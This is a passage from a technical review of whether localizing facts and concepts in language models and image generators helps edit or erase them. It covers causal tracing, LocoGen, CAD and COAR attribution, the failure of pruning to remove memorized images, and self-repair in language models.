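The problem may be causal tracing rather than localization in general. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that methods which score components by their effect on the output tend to find the wrong ones to edit. These methods favour components that extract a fact from the residual stream and turn it into an answer. Editing those components can stop the model from giving the fact when asked in one way, while leaving the fact in the model. Guo and colleagues recommend editing the earlier MLPs that look up the fact and add it to the subject's representation.

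To find these MLPs, they used 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, after each layer to predict the athlete's sport from the activations. Its accuracy rose sharply over layers 2–7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2–8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they took the MLPs in those layers as the lookup stage. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such a probe, so they first identified the heads and MLPs that affect the answer directly, then searched for the MLPs that act through them.

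Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the selected components by gradient descent, so their edits are not training-free. On prompts in the same format as the training examples, every localization worked about equally well, as the results of Hase and colleagues would suggest. In other formats, the results differed. In one task, they trained the models to forget which sport basketball players play, then tested them with multiple-choice questions. The models still picked the true sport 11% of the time after the lookup layers were fine-tuned, compared with 85% for components chosen by causal tracing. But fine-tuning the whole model gave 20%, so most of the improvement over causal tracing could be had without localization.

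They also tested whether forgotten facts would come back, by changing the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, retraining the models on the true sports of half of them, and testing the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts after edits guided by tracing and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. An appendix again reports that fine-tuning the whole model, or randomly chosen parts of it, was competitive with fine-tuning the lookup layers. This test is therefore stronger evidence against tracing than for the lookup analysis.

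The case for finer localization is strongest on multiple-choice questions, where editing the lookup layers beat every alternative that Guo and colleagues tried. The advantage also held when they zeroed a similar number of weights in each set of components instead of fine-tuning them, although they used gradient training to select those weights. But they did not test a simple rule of always fine-tuning the MLPs in the early and middle layers that ROME edits by default. That rule might do as well, since layers 2–8 lie close to those layers. Choosing MLPs at random doesn't test this, because many of them will be in late layers. Guo and colleagues also use one set of components for a whole group of facts, so their results do not contradict the finding that a single fact's trace is uninformative. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) do select components for each fact,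 but they too train the weights, and their aim is multi-step reasoning.

### Models that fill in masked text

The models discussed so far all write from left to right. A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blank positions, called masks, and fills them in over several steps. At each step, every position can draw on the text before and after it. There was little reason to assume that such a model would recall facts in the same place as a left-to-right model.

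*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, by Haewon Park and Yohan Jo, compares two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with left-to-right models of similar size, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. Using causal tracing, Park and Jo found the same site of fact recall in all four models, the early and middle MLPs at the last token of the subject. The site's causal effect was weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts that both models in a pair predicted with equal confidence, which suggests that diffusion models spread recall more widely. When Park and Jo used MEMIT in this region to insert 500 CounterFact facts at once, 91% of the edits succeeded in LLaDA and 97% in Dream.

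Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TimeROME-DLM*, reach the opposite conclusion about the site. They traced LLaDA across generation steps and layers, and found the strongest effects in the residual stream at layers 8–19, early in generation. MLPs had little effect. The researchers report that ROME and MEMIT edits at the usual site either did nothing or destroyed facts the model was supposed to keep.

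Differences in procedure probably explain part of the conflict. Yao and colleagues restored one MLP at one layer and one step, while Park and Jo restored ten neighbouring layers. Restoring a single MLP has almost no effect even in a left-to-right model, so a weak effect in LLaDA is not evidence that the site is absent. Yao and colleagues also averaged over only eight facts, all from invented biographies used to fine-tune the model. Their failed edits are harder to explain, though Park and Jo did adapt MEMIT by adding masks to every prompt it uses.

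The editing method that Yao and colleagues propose does not change the weights. At layer 19, it compares each token's activation with stored vectors for the edited subjects and adds a correction in proportion to the match. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) treats this as too different from a weight update for a direct comparison. The method can still be used to test whether tracing shows where to edit, because the trace identified particular steps as well as layers. The log-probability of the answers to be forgotten fell by about 83 nats (units of the natural logarithm) when the correction was applied at every step, but by only 32 when it was applied at a single step within the traced peak. The model may fill in the answer at any step, so an edit confined to one of them often misses it.

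Park and Jo tested the link between tracing and editing more directly by moving a four-layer editing window through each diffusion model. In LLaDA, the rank correlation between tracing effect and edit success across windows was 0.98. In Dream it was 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had declined. Both correlations use averages for each window, so even the high one doesn't show that tracing an individual fact would help choose where to edit that fact. Poor measurement probably doesn't explain Dream's low figure, because two other localization methods, one based on gradients and one on ablation, each had a rank correlation of 0.98 with causal tracing in that model. Park and Jo chose their editing layers by trying them.

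They also found an exception to the rule about token position in DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model. The tracing effect was strongest at the first token of the subject, but edits succeeded more often at the last token (91%) than at the first (62%).

Even at a well-chosen site, an edit could fail. When the new answer was one token long, 92% of edits succeeded in LLaDA and 97% in Dream. With four tokens, the rates fell to 27% and 34%, while LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 stayed at 89% and 95%. MEMIT had optimized the new value for a fully masked answer, but the model fills in a longer answer in stages, with some tokens revealed while others are still masked. In 53% of the four-token LLaDA edits that were correct when fully masked, revealing one correct token made at least one of the others wrong. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers in the optimization and edited the same layers, success on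 four-token answers rose to 73% in LLaDA and 80% in Dream. The new procedure also used more optimization steps, but in LLaDA those extra steps alone raised success only to 39%.

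## Does locating a concept in an image generator show where to edit it?

In language models, tracing an individual fact barely helps in choosing which layer to edit. In image generators, researchers have searched for concepts in the text encoder, the cross-attention layers and the rest of the denoising network, and edited what they found. The results differed greatly between models.

### One layer in the text encoder

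Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion v1.4 in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. For a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", they added noise to the artist's name and restored one layer at a time, repeating the restoration at every denoising step. They used CLIP-Score to measure whether the style came back. CLIP-Score is the similarity between an image and a caption according to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They traced objects, styles, colours and actions, using 1,344 captions.

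In the denoising network, restoring any one of many different layers could bring a concept back, and which layers worked depended on the kind of concept. Restoring the first self-attention layer, which passes information between regions of the picture, recovered styles but not objects, colours or actions. Restoring cross-attention layers mostly had little effect, even though the prompt enters through them. The researchers then replaced the whole prompt with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one. Some restored layers still brought the object back, so their activations must already have contained enough information to determine it.

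The text encoder gave a much simpler result. Of its 24 layers (12 self-attention layers and 12 MLPs), only the first self-attention layer could restore the concept, and only at the last token of the concept's name. This was true for all four kinds of concept, and the same state appeared in Stable Diffusion v2-1, which has a larger encoder.

Basu and colleagues built an editing method, Diff-QuickFix, on this finding. It changes the output matrix of the first self-attention layer by solving the same ridge problem as TIME. The input is the weighted sum that attention computes at "Van Gogh", and the target is the layer's current output for a neutral phrase such as "painting". The edit takes less than a second, about a thousandth of the time needed by the fine-tuning methods they tested, and it removed styles and objects about as well. When they updated outdated facts, such as who is president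 of the United States, the CLIP-Score for the wrong person fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and the score for the right person rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Removing the styles of 50 artists at once lowered the score for the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21.

Applying the same edit to each of the other 11 self-attention layers produced images much like those of the unedited model. Tracing had therefore predicted both where the edit would work and where it would fail. In GPT-J, by contrast, Hase and colleagues found that ROME succeeded at almost every layer they tried.

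The difference probably comes from how the two methods choose their targets. ROME searches for a value that makes the whole model produce the new answer, so it can override what other layers contribute. Diff-QuickFix makes one layer respond to "Van Gogh" as it already responds to "painting", without searching for a value. It can remove only what that layer contributes, so it depends on editing the right layer. Causal tracing also tests nearly the same change, because both methods replace one layer's output with what that layer produces under another condition.

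The result is weaker evidence about individual concepts, because tracing identified the same layer for all of them. Once that layer was known, an editor could use it for every concept without further tracing.

Knowing which layer to edit also didn't show which prompts the edit would fail on. After Basu and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "Starry night painting" still produced it. They note that this prompt shares no tokens with the artist's name. But the edit worked for "Dutch artist with one ear", which doesn't contain the name either, so the missing name can't fully explain the failure unless the original model never connected that description with Van Gogh. In another test they replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, and the tower still appeared when a prompt mentioned the scenery of Paris. The edit had not changed the denoising network, so the network could still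 draw the tower in response to words other than its name.

### The same search in newer models

In 2024 Basu and colleagues repeated the tracing on SD-XL and DeepFloyd and found no single state in either model's text encoders that could restore a concept. SD-XL combines two CLIP-type encoders, while DeepFloyd uses T5, which is from a different family. They conclude that a single causal state appears only when a model uses just one CLIP encoder. That fits the models they tested, but they don't explain why adding a second encoder would make the state disappear.

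Tracing the denoising networks didn't help much either. Concepts were spread over many layers in Stable Diffusion v2-1 and over about 5% of the layers in SD-XL, and no layer in DeepFloyd had a strong effect. A layer that tracing finds may still be unsuitable for a closed-form edit, because many layers in these networks contain nonlinear steps, so no single equation gives the weights that would produce a chosen output.

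### LocoGen: a different prompt for a few layers

Basu and colleagues therefore replaced tracing with LocoGen, which looks only at cross-attention layers, where a closed-form edit is possible.

To find the layers that control Van Gogh's style, LocoGen starts with pairs of prompts, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and "a house in the style of a painting". It gives the second prompt to a window of a few adjacent cross-attention layers and the first prompt to all the others. The model generates an image, and the CLIP-Score measures how well the image still matches the first prompt. LocoGen averages this score over many pairs, then moves the window by one layer and repeats the process. The window with the lowest average controls the style.

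LocoGen handles objects the same way, for example with "dog" in place of "Snoopy". For an outdated fact, the second prompt names the correct person, and LocoGen picks the window that makes the images match that prompt best. LocoGen uses the smallest window size that brings the score past a chosen threshold.

LocoGen searches only sets of adjacent layers, which makes the search feasible. SD-XL's 70 cross-attention layers form about 12 million possible sets of five, but only 66 of these consist of adjacent layers. This restriction means LocoGen cannot find two distant layers that control a style together.

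The table lists the first layer of the window LocoGen selected in each model. OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, another image generator.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts | Layers in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-v1-5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| SD-v2-1 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| SD-XL | 45 | 15 | 45 | 3 or 5 |
| DeepFloyd | 12 (Van Gogh), 16 (Monet) | depends on the prompt | 6 (British monarch), 12 (US president) | 3 |

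Basu and colleagues give conflicting window sizes for two models, though the starting layers don't conflict. For style in SD-v2-1, they report two layers in the main text but three in a figure caption and an appendix. For SD-XL, the main text lists three layers for styles and facts and five for objects, the caption lists five for facts, and the appendix lists five for the model as a whole.

The locations in SD-v1-5 carried over to OpenJourney despite the extra training, so someone who had mapped SD-v1-5 could have predicted where they would be in OpenJourney. The locations carried over only partly to SD-v2-1, which has a similar denoising network but a different text encoder.

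These results are compatible with the earlier tracing, in which cross-attention layers hardly mattered, because the two methods test different things. Tracing tests whether one clean layer is enough to bring the style back while the other layers still receive a noisy prompt. LocoGen tests whether the style disappears when a few layers stop receiving the artist's name and all the others still get it. If the style needs a layer but also needs others, that layer can fail the first test and pass the second. The second test is the relevant one for an editor who wants to remove a style.

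Basu and colleagues also had five people compare 132 pairs of images made with and without the prompt swap, and report that the raters confirmed the effect in 92.58% of cases. This measure is generous, because the raters scored each change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete) and any score above 1 counted as confirmation. For styles, only 37.5% of the scores were 4 or 5, compared with 62.2% for objects and 86.7% for facts. The pairs came from the four models other than DeepFloyd, and the prompt was swapped only in the windows of layers that LocoGen had chosen. The ratings confirm that these layers affect the attribute, but the evidence that other layers affect it less comes from CLIP-Scores alone.

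### From the prompt swap to the edit

LocoEdit builds the prompt swap into the key and value matrices of the chosen window, so the swap previews the edit. If the new matrices matched their targets for every token, the edited model would produce the same image from the original prompt as the unedited model did during the swap.

The edits worked in every model except DeepFloyd. CLIP-Scores fell for removed styles and objects and rose for updated facts. On SD-v1-5, LocoEdit matched earlier methods for styles, did better than Diff-QuickFix for facts and did slightly worse for objects. Basu and colleagues say the object results were weaker because the edit changes only some of an object's features, but they consider this enough to remove a trademarked character.

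The edits removed styles more strongly in SD-v1-5 and OpenJourney than in SD-v2-1 and SD-XL. Human raters also gave the prompt swaps scores of 4 or 5 more often in the first two models (57.6% and 62.4%) than in the other two (43.0% and 49.7%). The swap may therefore help predict how strong an edit will be as well as where to make it. But this compares only four models, and the ratings combine styles, objects and facts.

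It is less clear how much the choice of window contributes. Basu and colleagues compared LocoEdit with an edit of all cross-attention layers and showed example images in which the wider edit gets objects and facts wrong. They reported no edits in other windows of the same size, so their results don't show whether edits get worse as the LocoGen score gets weaker. Causal tracing failed that test in language models. Their results do suggest that a local edit does little harm to ordinary images. On 320 prompts that combined everyday objects with places, removing a style lowered the average CLIP-Score from 30.04 to 29.99, and removing an object lowered it to 29.40.

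They also tried to narrow the location in SD-v1-5 from layers to neurons. They ranked the 1,280 outputs of the key and value matrices by how much their activity differed between prompts with and without an artist's name, then switched off the highest-ranked ones while the model ran. Switching off 50 weakened the style and switching off 100 weakened it more, but image quality fell too, probably because the same neurons carry other visual information. The ranking showed which neurons to remove first, but not how many an editor could remove before the damage outweighed the benefit.

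### DeepFloyd: a known location and a failed edit

In DeepFloyd, LocoGen found windows of three layers that controlled the attributes, although tracing had found nothing there. The windows varied with the prompt. The one for the British monarch's identity started at layer 6 and the one for the US president's at layer 12, so an editor would have to run a new search for every concept. LocoEdit, a closed-form edit, failed at the layers the search found, even though the prompt swap worked there.

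Basu and colleagues suggest that the text encoder is responsible, because LocoEdit targets only the last token of the concept's name. In a CLIP encoder, each token's vector can contain information only from that token and the ones before it, so the last token of "Van Gogh" is the first whose vector can reflect the whole name. In T5, each token's vector can contain information from every token in the prompt, so the vectors for "house" and "style" may also carry information about Van Gogh. Unlike LocoEdit, the prompt swap replaced the vectors of all the tokens.

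This explanation is a plausible hypothesis, but they didn't test it by fitting the edit to all the tokens, which they expect would destroy too much of the model's other information. The encoders also differ less than they first appear to, because tokens after the name can draw on it in a CLIP encoder too.

A bigger difficulty is that the edited model mostly produced "non-semantic" images, according to Basu and colleagues. If the style were still reaching the image through other tokens, the model should have kept producing images in Van Gogh's style. The result suggests instead that the edit damaged the model's response to the rest of the prompt. The ridge formula could cause this damage, because an edit aimed at one token will affect all the tokens in a prompt if T5 gives them similar vectors. This is only a guess about DeepFloyd, but anyone with the encoder could check it by calculating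 the effect on the other tokens before editing.

Another check would have been to repeat the prompt swap while changing only the last token of the name. If the style survived, even a perfect edit of that token could not remove it, while an incoherent image would show that the layers cannot handle a mixture of vectors from two prompts. LocoGen failed to predict the result in DeepFloyd because it tested a more complete change than the one LocoEdit makes.

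### Diffusion transformers

Many newer image generators use a stack of transformer blocks as the denoising network. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) studied three of these diffusion transformers: PixArt-α (28 blocks), FLUX (57 blocks) and SANA (10 blocks). Their set of concepts included more than a thousand artists, along with celebrities, landmarks, animals, copyrighted characters and unsafe content.

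LocoGen has to generate images for every window before it can compare them. Zarei and colleagues instead rank the blocks by a quantity that they record while the model generates images normally. In a given block, the contribution of prompt token j to image region i is

cᵢⱼ = ‖Σₕ aᵢⱼʰ vⱼʰ Wₒʰ‖

where h runs over the attention heads, a is the weight that the region gives to the token, v is the token's value vector and Wₒ is the matrix that writes the head's output. A block scores highly if the tokens that name the concept add a lot to the picture there. The researchers average the contributions over regions, prompts and random starting points, and select the K blocks with the highest scores.

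A ranking made this way is a prediction until someone intervenes on the model. Zarei and colleagues tested it on prompts held out of the ranking. They gave the top K blocks a neutral version of each prompt, such as one with "a character" in place of "the Batman". In PixArt-α, doing this to four blocks removed the recognizable style of about 80% of the artists. In FLUX, doing it to two blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, while animals were spread across more blocks. SANA concentrated most kinds of concept in a few blocks.

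The ranking picked good blocks, but a search found better ones. For artistic styles in PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues also tried every window of six adjacent blocks and kept the one that removed the most style. That window lowered the CLIP-Score by 0.0232. The six top-ranked blocks lowered it by 0.0194, or 84% as much, with about one twenty-eighth of the computation. On a separate measure of style similarity, the ranked blocks achieved 86% of the best window's reduction. The comparison doesn't include six randomly chosen blocks, so we can't tell how much the ranking improves on chance.

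The method also doesn't determine K, the number of blocks to change. Picasso's style usually disappeared after a swap in six to eight blocks, but Van Gogh's took about 12. An editor can find K only by changing more and more blocks and measuring the output images. Zarei and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that the pattern of contributions across blocks might eventually give K directly.

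The researchers looked for a rule about which styles need more blocks. They grouped artists by the number required and used GPT-4o, a language model, to identify what each group had in common. According to its output, abstract, simple styles needed fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. This is plausible, but it was based on artists whose K was already known, and the researchers didn't use it to predict K for new artists.

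The prompt swap changes the blocks' input but not their weights. For lasting removal, Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned the top five blocks of PixArt-α, so this edit was not training-free. Across 30 artists, it removed styles about as well as fine-tuning the whole model and did less harm to other styles and to image quality. It was also 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory. Some of the benefit may come from changing fewer weights. As with the lookup layers in language models, there is no comparison with an equally small set of blocks chosen by a simple rule.

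### Memorized training images

These studies tried to remove something that appears in many different pictures, but other edits are meant to remove a single picture. Image generators sometimes memorize a training image and reproduce it almost exactly, which may expose private or copyrighted material. Two training-free methods, NeMo and Wanda, try to find the weights responsible and set them to zero, a form of ablation called pruning. NeMo selects neurons with unusual activity in the value matrices of cross-attention, and Wanda selects MLP weights that are large and receive strong input.

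*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested NeMo and Wanda on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using captions known to trigger memorized images. Before pruning, the model reproduced 98% of the images when given their original captions. Pruning with NeMo reduced this to 20% and pruning with Wanda reduced it to zero, so by the usual standard both methods had found the right weights.

The researchers then searched for other inputs that would make the pruned models produce the same images. They recovered 99% of the images after pruning with NeMo and 72% after pruning with Wanda. The same search almost never reproduced training images that the model had not memorized, so the recovered images did not come from the search alone. The pruned models could still produce the memorized images, though they no longer did so from the captions. The results were similar in Stable Diffusion v2.0.

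Kowalczuk and colleagues next examined whether the weights each method selects belong to a particular image. They took 100 inputs that all produced the same picture, ran the pruning method on each, and measured how much pairs of selections overlapped. The overlap is the number of weights selected for both inputs divided by the number selected for at least one. Two selections of 100 weights with 60 in common would score 60/140, or 0.43.

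For Wanda, the overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was above 0.8 in every layer except the first, where it was about 0.6. NeMo's high values are partly an artefact, because the researchers scored a layer as 1 when the method selected nothing in it, and NeMo selected nothing in three of its seven layers. Selections for captions of different memorized images also overlapped about as much, so the choice of weights depended on the input at least as much as on the memorized image.

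NeMo and Wanda also selected different layers from each other, but this is weaker evidence that memorization has no fixed location. The two methods examine different kinds of weights, so their selections could not have matched exactly, and both could have found real parts of a larger mechanism.

When Wanda pruned 10% of the weights it examined instead of 1%, the images could no longer be recovered, but the model's other output suffered badly. Repeated rounds of NeMo, each aimed at newly found inputs, still left images retrievable. Kowalczuk and colleagues had more success fine-tuning all the weights against many inputs at once, which left only 2% of the images recoverable. This suggests that the ability to reproduce an image is spread widely through the network, although the success of changing every weight doesn't prove that every weight had to change.

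Most of this evidence comes from one old model, because no other has a comparably large public set of captions for memorized images. A user could not have typed the inputs that recovered the images, so these inputs matter most when a developer releases a model's weights and anyone can run the network on any input.

LocoGen's locations for styles could still be right even though pruning failed, because removing a style is a different task from removing an image. Van Gogh's style can appear in many pictures, but most prompts that call for it name him and so depend on the same few cross-attention layers. Blocking his name's effect there mostly removes the style. Removing one memorized image requires blocking every way of generating it while leaving similar pictures available, and a location found from one caption covers only one of those ways.

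Concept-erasure methods can therefore fail to remove memorized images. Kowalczuk and colleagues tried two that use fine-tuning, ESD and Concept Ablation, and could still recover 98% and 97% of the memorized images, respectively. Gu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *TACO*, locate copied content in regions of the picture during the last denoising steps instead of searching for weights.

The results on memorized images limit what we can conclude from locating a concept. LocoGen shows which layers let the prompt control a style, and LocoEdit changes how those layers respond to the artist's name. Neither tests whether the rest of the network can still produce the style. Basu and colleagues likewise acknowledged in 2023 that Diff-QuickFix leaves the concept in the denoising network, so a carefully optimized prompt might still bring it back.

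## Can the effect of removing components be calculated beforehand?

NeMo and Wanda choose weights to set to zero, but they don't predict how much the model's output will change as a result. Component attribution is an attempt to do that. It gives every component a score for a particular output, so that removing a set of components should lower the output by roughly the sum of their scores:

output without the set R ≈ output of the whole model − Σ sᵢ, summed over the components i in R

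If three components have scores of 2, 1 and −0.5, removing the first and the third should lower the output by 1.5. Removing only the third should raise it by 0.5. With accurate scores, an editor could calculate the effect of any removal without trying it. But the effects need not add up, because the components of a network interact.

### Scores from random ablations

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) obtains the scores with a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). For a given input, COAR zeroes a random few percent of the components and records the output. It repeats this 50,000 to 200,000 times with different random sets, then finds the scores that best fit the recorded outputs. For an image classifier, the output is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class.

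They tested the scores on random sets of components that the regression had not used. In ResNet-50, a classifier with 22,720 filters (small pattern detectors), they removed 5% of the filters at a time, and the correlation between predicted and actual margins averaged 0.65. A simpler method, which scores each filter by the change from removing it alone, gave a correlation of only 0.34. COAR probably does better because its scores average each filter's effect over many networks that are also missing other filters, as in the test.

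The method also worked in two language models. For GPT-2 on short stories, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when 1% of the components were removed and 0.83 when 5% were removed. For Phi-2 on yes-or-no questions, it was 0.66 and 0.58. The effects add up less well as more components are removed.

A correlation of 0.65 means that the scores account for about 42% of the variance in the margin across random sets. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so it would be perfect even if every real effect were three times the predicted one. These results show that the scores can rank removals fairly well, but the results are weaker evidence about the size of each effect. The predictions are made beforehand in a narrow sense, since COAR has to remove components thousands of times on an input before it can predict the next removal on that input.

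### From scores to edits

Shah and colleagues also used the scores to choose edits, with a procedure called COAR-EDIT. It compares each component's scores on examples where the editor wants to change the model's behavior with its scores on reference examples where the behavior should stay the same. It then zeroes the k components for which the two differ most reliably. Zeroing eight filters in ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy intact.

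Other edits were effective on inputs not used to choose the components. In one experiment, a classifier's training images contained a backdoor, a blue square that made it mistake other objects for airplanes. Using ten pairs of images with and without the square, COAR-EDIT picked 25 filters to remove. Accuracy on test images with the square rose from 37% to 84%, and accuracy on images without it changed by no more than one percentage point. Another experiment used COAR-EDIT to try to stop misleading words in photographs from changing how CLIP classified them. COAR-EDIT chose the components using artificially added words, but the edit also raised accuracy on photographs with real written words from 54% to 86%.

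Shah and colleagues present these edits as evidence that localization can help with editing, in contrast to the results of Hase and colleagues. The two findings are compatible, because COAR tests the same change that COAR-EDIT makes, whereas causal tracing tests a different change from the one ROME makes. The scores don't determine k, the number of components to remove, so the editor has to choose it by trial, for instance by testing several values on separate examples.

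### Weight times gradient

COAR would be very slow for an image generator, which needs many denoising steps to produce a single output. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, propose a shortcut called CAD (Component Attribution for Diffusion Model). Its components are individual weights. Let J measure how strongly the model generates a concept. The gradient ∂J/∂w gives the change in J for a small change in the weight w, and removing the weight changes it by −w. If J changed along a straight line, removal would therefore lower it by

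s = w × ∂J/∂w

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 has a score of 0.1. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores of all the weights, and a complete edit takes about a minute. The edit is training-free because it uses the gradients only to choose which weights to zero.

To erase a concept, Nguyen and colleagues define J as the squared difference between the noise the network predicts for a prompt that names the concept and the noise it predicts for an empty one. When J is zero, naming the concept has no effect. Their editing method, CAD-Erase, zeroes the weights with the highest scores.

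They tested the formula directly in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In each of 1,000 trials, they removed a small random portion of the weights and compared the actual change in J with the sum of the scores. They report a high correlation between the two.

Shah and colleagues had less success with essentially the same formula. It was one of the simpler methods they compared with COAR, and none of these had a correlation above 0.34 when they removed 5% of the filters in ResNet-50. The size of the removal may explain the difference, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and zeroing a few scattered weights is closer to that than zeroing 5% of all filters.

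The edits themselves were effective. Nguyen and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, by zeroing 0.1% of the weights, then had a ResNet-50 classifier label 500 generated images per class. The share of images it recognized as the erased object fell from 78% to 1.8% on average, and from 76.2% to 1.6% for "church". To suppress nudity, they removed 0.075% of the weights, and a nudity detector's count on a standard set of prompts fell from 798 to 43. The CLIP-Score on ordinary prompts hardly changed (31.32 before the edit and 31.30 after).

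### From random weights to the highest-scoring ones

The test does not establish that CAD predicted these results, because it removed random weights, while CAD-Erase removes those with the highest scores. Picking the highest scores favours weights whose scores are too high, so errors that cancel out over a random set may not cancel in the selected one. The scores of the selected weights could also add up to more than J, in which case the formula would predict a negative J, which is impossible because J is a squared difference.

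The test also measured J, while the edits are judged by the images the model generates. An experiment in the appendix suggests that the two may be only loosely related. Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the weights with negative scores by a constant instead of zeroing those with positive scores, which should also suppress the concept. By the straight-line formula, multiplying the weights by 1.5 should have half the effect of doubling them. But the average accuracy on the target classes stayed at 78% at 1.5 and fell to 3.5% at 2. The formula may have failed to predict J, or J may have fallen steadily while the images remained recognizable until it passed some threshold. In either case, an editor could not have used the sum of the scores to choose the multiplier.

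Edits based on the scores were also poor in some parts of the network. The next table shows the average results when Nguyen and colleagues applied CAD-Erase separately to each of four module types. The unedited model scored about 78% in both columns.

| Modules edited | Accuracy on the erased class | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward (MLP) | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
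| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual connections | 19.0% | 20.9% |

The successful object edits described earlier were all in the feed-forward layers. Removing high-scoring weights from cross-attention erased less of the target and did far more unintended damage, although closed-form edits such as UCE work well on those layers. Nguyen and colleagues infer that weights outside the feed-forward layers serve many concepts at once. An editor would have had to run the experiment to learn this, since the scores for the target concept don't show it.

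Even in the feed-forward layers, removing weights to erase one concept also damaged others. Erasing "garbage truck" lowered accuracy on the other nine classes from 77.4% to 63.7%. Erasing Rembrandt's style could affect Caravaggio's, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to components that the two similar styles share. CAD-Erase picks weights by their scores for the target alone, whereas COAR-EDIT also considers the reference examples. The same formula could forecast the damage by adding up the scores for Caravaggio of the weights to be removed for Rembrandt, but Nguyen and colleagues leave the study of shared components to future work. Inputs designed to bring back erased concepts still succeeded in some trials.

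### Negative components

A component with a negative score should suppress the concept, so removing it should make the concept appear more often. CAD-Amplify removes such weights. It uses a different J, the negative of the training loss on images of the concept, so a higher J means a better fit to those images. The classifier recognized 7.2% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images of cassette players before CAD-Amplify and 27.6% after. The figure for chain saws rose from 69.0% to 98.2%.

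There is a reason to expect negative components. By the end of training, each weight's average gradient over all the training images is close to zero. A weight's scores for all the concepts in the training data must then roughly cancel, so a weight that helps with some concepts will have negative scores for others. By this argument, removing weights to improve accuracy on cassette players should make something else worse, and accuracy on the other classes did fall, from 86.1% to 82.4%.

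Removing these weights altogether had an effect in the predicted direction, which is more informative because the gradient only describes small changes. The size of the effect was harder to predict. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, CAD-Amplify raised recognition of parachutes from 63.2% to 96.4%, but recognition of cassette players only from 15.6% to 18.6%.

### Two components that back each other up

Adding up scores can fail completely when one component can replace another. Suppose components A and B each contribute 1 to a behaviour, but a later layer caps the total at 1. Removing either one changes nothing, and removing both eliminates the behaviour. No pair of scores can predict all three results, because both scores would have to be 0 to match the single removals but add up to 1 to match the joint removal.

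| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted from single removals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from weight times gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted by regression, each removed 5% of the time | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The total is well above the cap, so a small change in A or B has no effect and the gradient is zero. Regression does slightly better because both components are occasionally missing from the same random set. But if each is missing independently from 5% of the sets, both are missing from only one set in 400, so the fitted scores are far too small.

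Tests on random ablations rarely expose this problem, for the same reason. The correlation in such tests can be high even when the model has many pairs like A and B. Someone who wants to remove the behaviour would give both components low priority, or might remove a dominant component and find that its backup takes over.

### Self-repair in language models

Something similar happens in real language models, which researchers call self-repair. When someone ablates one component, later components change their output and partly make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on a different prompt, and recorded the change in the top answer's logit, which is the score the model gives a token before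 converting scores into probabilities.

They compared this total effect with the layer's direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the logit if later layers don't respond to the ablation. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be larger because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

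McGrath and colleagues warn that ranking components by the effect of ablating them can be misleading. A component may contribute a lot in the intact model and still have a small ablation effect because other components can compensate for its removal.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next, even for a single head. An editor therefore can't assume 70% compensation and multiply the direct effect by 0.3. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the original loss, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to what happened after ablation.

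A normalization step called LayerNorm causes part of this repair without any backup component. Before a model calculates its logits, LayerNorm divides the final state by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the division leaves the other components' contributions slightly larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and a head contributes 0.5 to it. If removing the head makes the remaining contributions 2% larger, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02, or 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30% of self-repair. The strength of the mechanism depends on the kind of ablation, so a forecast made for one kind may be wrong for another.

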